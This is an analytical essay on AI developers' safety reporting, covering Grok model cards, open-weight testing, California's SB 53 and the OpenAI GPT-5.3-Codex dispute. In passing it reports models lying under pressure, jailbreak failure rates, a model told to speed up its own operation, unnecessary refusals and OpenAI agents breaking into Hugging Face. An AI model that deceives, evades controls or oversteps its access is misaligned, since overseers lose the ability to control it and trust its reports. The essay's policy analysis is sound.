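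Eight days after launching Grok 4, xAI had still not published a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company didn't respond when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said the company had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a report three months earlier, but it had published one for o3, its strongest model at the time, while xAI had published none for Grok 4, its own strongest model.

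xAI had promised in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. Like Google, it could say that the promise set no deadline. But Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, whereas Musk introduced Grok 4 as smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline.

### What the Grok 4 card contained

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives 20 August as the date of its last update, six weeks after the launch. xAI may have posted an earlier version in between. The card is about eight pages long and deals almost entirely with safety, and some of its results are unflattering.

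The most serious results concern biology. Without its safeguards, the version of Grok 4 that xAI sold to developers through its API scored 60 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the consumer version scored 71 per cent. Human experts average 22 per cent. xAI acknowledged that the model significantly exceeded experts and said it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons. It didn't explain why the consumer version scored higher or say which scoring format it had used, although the choice of format had changed o3's score on the same test by 15 points.

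Grok 4 also did badly on honesty. xAI used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Grok 4 did so 43 per cent of the time, even though xAI had put an instruction to be honest in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

xAI relied on the system prompt for much of Grok 4's safety. The model answered almost none of the thousands of harmful requests that xAI tried, including when testers used known tricks to get around its rules. The card says that adding the refusal policy to the prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, but it gives no figures for the model without the policy. A reader can't tell whether the prompt removed a small problem or a very large one.

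xAI also didn't test for help with radiological or nuclear weapons, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor the materials. That is a fair reason to give these tests a lower priority, though a short test could have confirmed the reasoning. xAI wrote that outside testers had found Grok 4 less capable at hacking than a human professional, but it didn't name the testers or give their results. The card includes no test for hateful posts and doesn't mention the events of July. Overall, xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a "low risk" of malicious use and loss of control.

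Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 on its cloud service, reports less favorable results. It warns on its product page, *Grok 4*, that its own tests found the model "less aligned" than the others in the same range, with lower scores on safety and resistance to attack. Microsoft has a commercial reason to play down such a finding, so the warning deserves some weight. Both companies' results could be accurate if Microsoft tested the model without xAI's system prompt, in which case the figures missing from xAI's card would matter more.

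### Longer cards that are harder to compare

xAI was quicker with its next two cards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) both carry the date on which the model came out. But the Grok 4.1 card reused the refusal test from Grok 4, and so did xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April. Grok 4 had already scored almost perfectly on that test. It could still reveal a serious decline in a later model, but it couldn't show an improvement.

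In 2026 the company became part of SpaceX, took the name SpaceXAI and started releasing models faster, with three flagship models in 75 days. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported, and Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September.

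SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated the day of the launch and runs to more than 40 pages, about five times the length of the Grok 4 card. Most of the growth is outside the safety material, which takes up 11 pages, while coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search take up 21. The card's stated "primary purpose" is to detail what the model can do, so that readers know where it is most useful. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published a month earlier, used similar words but defined capabilities as "the strengths and limitations" of the model. The Grok 4.6 card omits that definition.

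SpaceXAI did improve some things. It says that it tested the final version of Grok 4.6 unless it states otherwise, whereas many cards leave the tested version unclear. It also added a test of whether the model refuses requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. But it had changed nearly every test since Grok 4, so readers can learn little from the two cards about whether the models became safer.

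| Subject | Grok 4 | Grok 4.6 | Difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 60 per cent (API), 71 per cent (consumer) | 67.4 per cent | Text questions only for Grok 4; images too for Grok 4.6 |
| Lying under pressure | 43 per cent | 1.9 per cent | The newer test doesn't count obvious role-play as lying |
| Harmful requests answered | 0 per cent | 0.93 per cent | The newer set includes requests with well-hidden intent |
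| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 7 per cent | 0.04 per cent | Anthropic's test for Grok 4; an internal one for Grok 4.6 |
| Hacking | 43 per cent on Cybench | 79.7 per cent on CyberGym | Different tests |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 87 per cent | 90 per cent | Same test |

The apparent fall in lying is the clearest example. Excluding role-play is reasonable, since an actor reading a villain's lines isn't lying. But without a score for Grok 4 on the new test, nobody can say how much of the fall came from a more honest model. The only fair comparison available is with Grok 4.5, which scored only 0.67 per cent on the new test according to the Grok 4.6 card, so the newer model lied more often.

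Grok 4.6 got worse in other ways too. On StrongREJECT, a public set of attacks on a model's safeguards, it gave forbidden help 3.9 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Its failure rate in conversations about self-harm rose from 0.5 to 0.84 per cent. These rates are still low, and SpaceXAI was candid to publish them, but it didn't explain any of the increases. Five days after the launch, SpaceXAI corrected results on four tests, including those for self-harm and lying. The card lists the corrections without the original figures, so readers can't tell whether the changes were trivial.

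SpaceXAI concluded that Grok 4.6 fell below the thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge in its safety framework, which xAI (2025) had last updated in December. The card refers readers to the framework but doesn't give the score that would have exceeded those thresholds. It also omits the human scores that the Grok 4 card included. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as High risk in biology, and Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards, though both models scored lower on the virology test than Grok 4.6, which scored 67.4 per cent. Neither company relied on that test alone, and SpaceXAI may have used an easier format. Even so, SpaceXAI needed to argue more fully that a model with this score was below its thresholds.

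SpaceXAI differs even more from its rivals in how it treats automated AI research. Anthropic treats a model's ability to automate such research as a danger, and the Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for having no data on the subject. The Grok 4.6 card has a section on this ability, but presents it as a selling point. SpaceXAI told an early version of the model to speed up its own operation. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and proposed seven. Three now run in SpaceXAI's products, with gains of 1.5 and 3.1 per cent at two stages of processing. These gains are small, but SpaceXAI doesn't state in the card how large they would have to be before it treated them as a risk.

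SpaceXAI also gave an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to outside cyber evaluators and says they corroborated its results. It doesn't name the evaluators or report what they found. In the same card, it thanks 14 organisations by name for running benchmarks, mostly on coding, engineering and office work.

SpaceXAI and its competitors differ partly because they disagree about what counts as safe. In a post on biology, SpaceXAI argued that refusing routine scientific work can slow outbreak detection, and that this risk and the risk of helping someone malicious are "equally serious". Anthropic accepted many unnecessary refusals when it launched Fable 5, and a scientist might reasonably prefer SpaceXAI's approach.

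In an outside test, LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Grok 4.6 would help with neutralising a toxin or virus but not with redesigning one. Nearly all its refusals came from the model's own reasoning, while the other models tested relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation systems. A model that considers the purpose of a request can be more helpful to honest users. But if an attacker persuades the model that the purpose is good, there may be little else to stop the attack, so the worse result on StrongREJECT is a concern.

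SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) claimed that the model has the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) reported that it blocked 96.7 per cent of harmful requests on SpaceXAI's own hacking test. Grok 4.6 had complied with 6.9 per cent on the previous version of that test, so the two results can't be reliably compared. Grok 4.7 also has a new and larger base model, so SpaceXAI can't assume that the August results for dangerous capabilities still hold.

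### DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot

xAI's recent flagships are closed, so it can still change their safeguards or withdraw them. DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot are best known for open-weight models, over which they have no such control.

DeepSeek's report on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, describes the model's training in enough detail for other laboratories to try the method. The company taught R1 to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. But the report contains very little about how the model was evaluated. It averaged 0.22 in the Audit Cards survey, which works out at 2 points out of a possible 18.

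Later assessments of the company show the same split. DeepSeek finished one point above Meta on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a lot of credit for information about how a company builds its models, but the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek publishes much more that would help a researcher build a similar model than that would help someone judge whether its models could aid an attacker.

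Mistral also has a weak safety record, and it is less open about its technical work than DeepSeek. Its Transparency Index score fell sharply in 2025, and it also got an F from the Institute. Unlike DeepSeek, it made the Seoul commitments, so outsiders can hold it to its own promise as well as to good practice.

The Institute didn't grade Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is close to the frontier in some kinds of work. In a test of very long software projects, run by Abundant AI and reported in the Grok 4.6 card, it completed 48.1 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 50 per cent and ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 45 per cent. Anthropic published 319 pages on Fable 5. Skill at software is a good reason to check whether a model is dangerous in biology or hacking before letting everyone download it, though it doesn't prove that the model is.

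### Whether outsiders can do the testing instead

A defender of open weights can argue that a safety card matters less when anyone can examine the model itself. Outsiders don't need permission, and the developer can't limit their testing to three days, as OpenAI did with Apollo. They can test the exact version the public has. They can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals and see what a determined attacker could get from it, which the Alignment Research Center wanted to do with GPT-4 but couldn't.

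For some measurements, outside testing of an open-weight model is better than a system card, because the developer can't choose which results get published and several groups can check one another's work. When Meta released Llama 4 without any biology scores, anyone with the right equipment could have run the public multiple-choice test that same day.

But these tests begin after release, when nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. So the developer's own tests before release matter more for open weights than for closed ones, and they should include fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks.

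Outside testing also depends on someone wanting to pay for it. Companies that sell coding tools have an obvious reason to measure how well Kimi K3 writes software. Far fewer organisations have a reason to measure how well it troubleshoots work with a pathogen, and those that do may need biologists, expensive hardware and questions that are too dangerous to share. An academic who wants to test a Chinese model can't use Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons, for example, because they are private.

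Even when someone runs the right test, the public may not get the full result. Meta found that an open-weight model did about as well as Muse Spark on Meta's attack-related tasks, but it didn't name the model. If that model's developer had run a similar test and published the result, people hosting or building on the model would know how well it does on such tasks.

Outsiders can measure what a model does, but they usually can't establish what data it learned from, which tests the developer ran before release, or why the developer thought the risk was acceptable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Many open models learn partly from the output of other models, and their developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company that builds on such a model can't tell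 whether the model's refusal behavior came from its developer or from an earlier system with unknown faults.

Outside testing can therefore replace many of the scores in a card, but not the explanation a card should give of the developer's decision. Developers could close part of the gap by giving the weights to a few trusted testers some weeks before release and publishing the testers' findings with the model.

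### Popular models are no better documented

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found almost no link between a model's downloads and how much its model card covered. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation (an R² below 0.01), which suggests that customers may not be choosing models for their safety documentation. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card, and 376 cards had some safety-specific content. Coverage varied much more by developer. Cards from Meta and Google covered more safety topics, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models covered fewer. DeepSeek and Mistral had both sparse and fuller cards.

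The study measured "depth" by counting words related to safety and governance, not by checking the evidence behind claims. It found terms connected with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the documentation for 256 models, but this doesn't show that half the developers had tested for those risks. Meta's Llama 4 card, for example, discusses biological weapons but gives no test scores. Chae and colleagues similarly criticize safety sections that warn of harmful content but omit what the developer tested and when the safeguards fail.

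Another reason for caution is that all 500 models were already popular, so the study couldn't compare them with the many models that hardly anyone downloads. The earlier study of 32,000 cards found that better documentation had a moderate effect on downloads. The two findings could both be right if a card helps an obscure model get noticed but makes little difference once a model is well known. In that case, user demand would put the least pressure on the developers of the most widely used models to document them well.

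Rules on use don't fill the gap either. Only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. Most came with permissive licences that allow almost any use, and Chae and colleagues argue that such licences often override a separate policy. Developers of open-weight models also have few practical ways to find out who breaks the rules.

### Image and video generators

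Documentation is even thinner for some models that make pictures and video. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked whether the public cards of 14 widely used generators covered three subjects: risks to children, sexually explicit content in general, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The team came from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a non-profit that works to protect children from sexual abuse.

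| Documentation | Models |
|---|---|
| Covers all three subjects | Sora, Sora 2 |
| Covers explicit content only | DALL·E 3 |
| Has a card that covers none of them | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No card | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

The only three models whose cards covered any of these subjects were OpenAI's. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 covered none of them, and xAI had no card for Grok Imagine even though it was publishing cards for its text models. Kale and colleagues point out that a company may have safeguards it hasn't documented, so the audit doesn't measure how well any of these generators block abuse.

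Outside testing is least able to replace a system card when the risk is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even to test a model, so independent researchers can't try it and publish a failure rate. Developers face the same restriction and either test harmless stand-ins or avoid the subject. Most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, according to Kale and colleagues, and offenders fine-tune these on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

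A detailed card could also help offenders find the generators with the weakest protection, which is a good reason to withhold the wording of successful attacks. Developers should still disclose whether they removed abuse images from their training data, and whether they kept explicit material about adults separate from pictures of children, since a model can learn to combine the two. Kale and colleagues want governments to require developers to disclose whether they filtered their data for CSAM.

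## What the law now requires, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

xAI broke at most a voluntary promise when it released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025. Doing the same today could violate California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the framework requirement with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

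### Who has to report

Under SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Reaching that threshold would take about 70 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors if each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At two dollars an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Newer chips can do the same work for less.

Some well-known models fall below this threshold. Meta used 7.38 million H100 hours to pre-train Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Even if every chip had run constantly at its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the total would have been about 5 × 10^25 operations, or half the threshold. So Meta could probably release the same two models today without having to send California a report, although anyone can download them and Maverick slightly outscored the average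 human expert on virology. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes.

A computing threshold has one big advantage over the voluntary commitments, which is that it applies whether or not the developer considers its model to be at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report in the same month as a stronger model. Under SB 53, the stronger model would not excuse the missing report if GPT-4.1 was above the threshold. But outsiders often can't check which models are above it, because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclose very little about the computing power they use.

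The second threshold is based on revenue. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a wealthy company can't avoid the extra duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

### How short a report can be

Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts about a new model, none of which shows whether the model is dangerous. They are the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

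A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report, so companies that already publish cards need no new document.

The summaries could be very brief. A company might write that it had tested the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model had reached none of the framework's thresholds, that one outside firm had helped with the cyber tests, and that a senior committee had reviewed the results. With the seven basic facts, this would fit on one page. A court might require more, since SB 53 doesn't define a summary. But a developer has no explicit duty to state how many times it ran a test, which checkpoint it used, how hard it tried to draw out the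 model's abilities, or how long the testers had. In the earlier example, the developer could report that the model failed to break into a practice network without saying that it had tried ten times.

The subject matter is narrow too. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bias, advice on self-harm and most child safety problems fall outside the definition, so Meta could omit child safety figures for Muse Spark and still comply on that point.

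The law is stronger on timing. The report is due by the time the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This applies even if the developer calls the release "experimental" or a "preview". If Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out a year later, and if it was above the computing threshold, Google would have owed a report on the first day. The report would also have had to state how far outsiders had been involved in testing, which Google failed to do for weeks.

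This definition is stricter than the one British lawmakers asked Google to adopt, because it doesn't require the general public to have access. Google let vetted cyber defenders use Gemini 4 Argon up to two weeks before the date on the model's card. Unless they were mainly evaluating the model, a report was probably due when the first of them began using it. Google may still have met that deadline by posting an earlier version of the card or a short separate report.

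SB 53 gives developers more discretion over updates. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A company that releases an update every few weeks therefore has considerable control over how often it reports.

A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that published safety frameworks are often redacted. The requirement to explain redactions would help with the unexplained gaps that NTIA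 complained about, but a company that writes a four-sentence summary has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause names only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish the seven basic facts, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

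### The complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, so the designation was a precaution.

The complaint came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex. Since SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, deploying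 the model without them would be a violation even if it never harmed anyone.

The Midas Project thinks High cyber capability is enough to trigger the safeguards, but OpenAI says they are necessary only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the GPT-5.3-Codex card to clarify what it meant.

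OpenAI's reading makes sense as a safety policy, because a model that soon needs a person's help has fewer chances to carry out a harmful plan of its own, however good it is at hacking. But it may not be the policy OpenAI had published. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI published its clarification in the same document that announced the result, so nobody outside the company could object to the new reading before OpenAI relied on it. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have fixed them first.

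Even on OpenAI's reading, the model has to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", or indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its own system card, OpenAI promotes GPT-5.3-Codex for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A long task that a user can steer is different from weeks of independent work, but OpenAI needed to say where the threshold lies and how far below it the model was.

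SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception could protect OpenAI's claim that it had followed its framework, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, an honest misunderstanding could still be a violation, though it might reduce the fine.

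It also matters whether OpenAI clarified the framework or changed it, because SB 53 gives a large developer that makes a material change 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. Under that wording, a company could apparently relax a requirement the day before a launch and wait four weeks to tell the public why, which would be too late for customers deciding whether to adopt the model.

Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. For that, the Attorney General would have to prove several violations, for example by counting the missing safeguards and the compliance statements as separate ones. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action seems to have become public since then, so the dispute hasn't produced a ruling on how to read an ambiguous framework.

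On the published evidence, the Midas Project has the better argument about process, because OpenAI should have settled what its rule meant before applying it. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke the rule, because that depends on the exact wording and on tests that OpenAI itself considers indirect.

### Why a vague framework is safer for the company

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had classified the model cautiously and explained its reasoning in the card. A company that waited for definitive evidence before classifying a model as High would have triggered no extra requirements and given its critics much less information on which to base a complaint.

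Specific promises carry a similar risk. Suppose one company promises in its framework to give outside evaluators at least two weeks with every new model, while a competitor promises to consult them "where appropriate". If both then give their evaluators three days, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although its testing was no better. A lawyer at the first company would sensibly advise it to delete the two-week promise from the next version, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change with a justification.

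Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law asks only that a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed. He meant that OpenAI had no excuse for falling short of such a low standard. But because companies choose their own plans, they also have a reason to keep the standard low.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. However, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the law sets no minimum for any of them. A developer still can't publicly claim strict safeguards while following loose ones, because that would be a misleading statement.

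Companies can also set a much higher threshold for severe harm than the law does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI noted that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but a model that could help kill a hundred people may not trigger a capability threshold designed around thousands of deaths.

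Employees can provide a check that readers of a system card can't. Under SB 53, a frontier developer can't retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law would be less help to the testers who told newspapers about rushed evaluations at OpenAI, because this protection doesn't cover talking to the press, and a one-week test is a violation only if the company's framework promised a longer one.

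### Trusting and verifying

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, predicted that they might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said, a month after the law took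 effect, that it was too soon to judge it.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of the law's implementation whose lead writer was Carnegie's Scott Singer. The study is more favourable and presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that regulate early may lock in bad rules, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. Later laws can then draw on what everyone has learned.

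Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and list several decisions that California still has to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be. The Codex dispute raised this last question. If the state asked for precise frameworks, writing a vague one would no longer be the safest choice for a company. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government learns of serious incidents.

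Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. They know the field well, but their new employers have a stake in the subject, which is relevant when weighing the study's recommendation to trust companies to design their own precautions.

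The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, reached a similar view despite its different politics. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason not to write specific tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require a company to state which tests it ran, on which checkpoint and for how long, since those questions will still apply when today's tests are obsolete.

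For now, the checking is limited. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company may therefore have to report on a model it never sells, which partly fills the gap OpenAI left when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't see them.

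The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds, because most of the categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any reported injuries, so the incident would probably count only under the remaining category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did tell European regulators about the incident, and contrasts this with doubts about whether American state laws are equipped for such events.

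### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have largely copied California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's legislature sent its bill, SB 315, to the governor in June 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely mirrors California's and New York's laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three states nearly identical. New York does set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, but CSIS notes that its law has no whistleblower protection.

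Illinois made the biggest addition by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This answers the objection that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises. For example, a company whose records show three days of testing would find it harder to claim two weeks. Audits don't solve the problem of vague frameworks, because an auditor will usually find that a company kept a vague promise.

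The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends a detailed report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, while the public gets at most a summary. The report covers how the developer assessed the risks, what it found and why it considers the risks acceptable.

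| Rules | Who gets the report | When | Content | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public | By deployment, since January 2026 | Seven basic facts; large developers add four summaries | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public | From January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's, according to MultiState |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The public | Follows California's pattern; audits from 2028 | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Close to California's, according to MultiState |
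| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office; at most a summary for the public | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Full account of risks, tests and safeguards | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European arrangement is close to what Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wanted, in which companies give details confidentially to an expert reader instead of publishing them. But customers, researchers and journalists can't see whether the office asked hard questions. In California they can read the report, though they may learn very little from it. A company could satisfy both systems by giving Brussels a thorough confidential report and publishing a single page.

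OpenAI opposed earlier state efforts of this kind but endorsed the Illinois bill. It calls the pattern "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states in effect set a national standard. A company that operates everywhere has an interest in facing one set of rules, and these rules mostly require information that OpenAI already publishes. CSIS found that across the country, the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

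Even these laws might not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome" (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require audits and evaluations before deployment, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

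### Whether the rules burden small developers

A large company can assign a team to write reports, while a start-up with ten employees may have to take engineers off its product. If every developer had to produce a report like Anthropic's 319-page one, only the richest could afford to release a model.

The thresholds address most of this objection. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a company that can't spend tens of millions of dollars on training is very unlikely to reach 10^26 operations. A company that does reach it but has revenue below $500 million has to provide only the seven basic facts, which someone could write down in an afternoon.

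Start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model also seem to be exempt. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more computing power than the threshold, and a start-up that adds a small amount of training to a downloaded model hasn't done so. The exemption seems to apply even if the start-up's model is itself above the threshold, as a fine-tuned version of a very large open-weight model could be, because the original training counts towards a model's total.

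*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argues that rules for the largest models still affect the small companies that build on them. A developer could pass on its costs, or change what its customers may do with a model. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, so companies that the laws don't cover directly still have some of the work to do.

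A one-page transparency report can't account for much of that cost. Annual audits will cost more, but Illinois requires them only of large developers, which can spread the expense over many customers. Start-ups also benefit from disclosure. A small company building a medical product on someone else's model can't run its own biological or cyber tests, so it depends on what the developer publishes.

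The exemptions carry their own risk. The legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need further laws. The revenue test makes this less remote, because a new company with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales could train a model as powerful as Astra and release it with a contact address, a list of languages and no account of its risks.

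## Does competitive pressure explain the differences?

Between November 2025 and July 2026, companies competing for many of the same customers published safety reports that ranged from 26 to 319 pages. Because they all wanted to launch quickly, competitive pressure alone can't explain why one report was twelve times as long as another. It could explain part of the gap if some companies feel it more strongly than others. It could also explain why a given company tests its models for less time than it used to.

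| Developer | Timing | Depth | Candour | Outside evaluation | Reason the company or its staff gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; at launch for Gemini 3 Pro | 6 pages, then 26, then 217 for Gemini 4 Argon | Limited until Argon, when Google reported possible critical risks | Unnamed testers for Gemini 3 Pro; sections on outside tests for Argon | A preview didn't need the full report; the report is mainly a formal record |
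| OpenAI | Usually at launch; nothing for GPT-4.1 | Detailed for GPT-6 Astra; many other cards mostly report changes | High for Astra | Apollo had three days with Astra | New models build on earlier safety work |
| Anthropic | At launch, with some risk analysis weeks later | 150 to 319 pages for recent flagships | High, including its own mistakes | AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 | Withheld some internal figures "for competitive reasons" |
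| Meta | At launch for Llama 4; report dated 20 days after launch for Muse Spark | No dangerous-capability scores, then 160 pages | Low, then fairly high | None named, then several | Muse Spark was more capable |
| xAI | Up to six weeks late for Grok 4; launch day for Grok 4.6 | 8 pages, then more than 40, of which 11 cover safety | Some poor results, with little explanation | Unnamed for dangerous capabilities | The card is mainly there to describe what the model can do |

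DeepSeek and Mistral have published too little about risk to fill a row.

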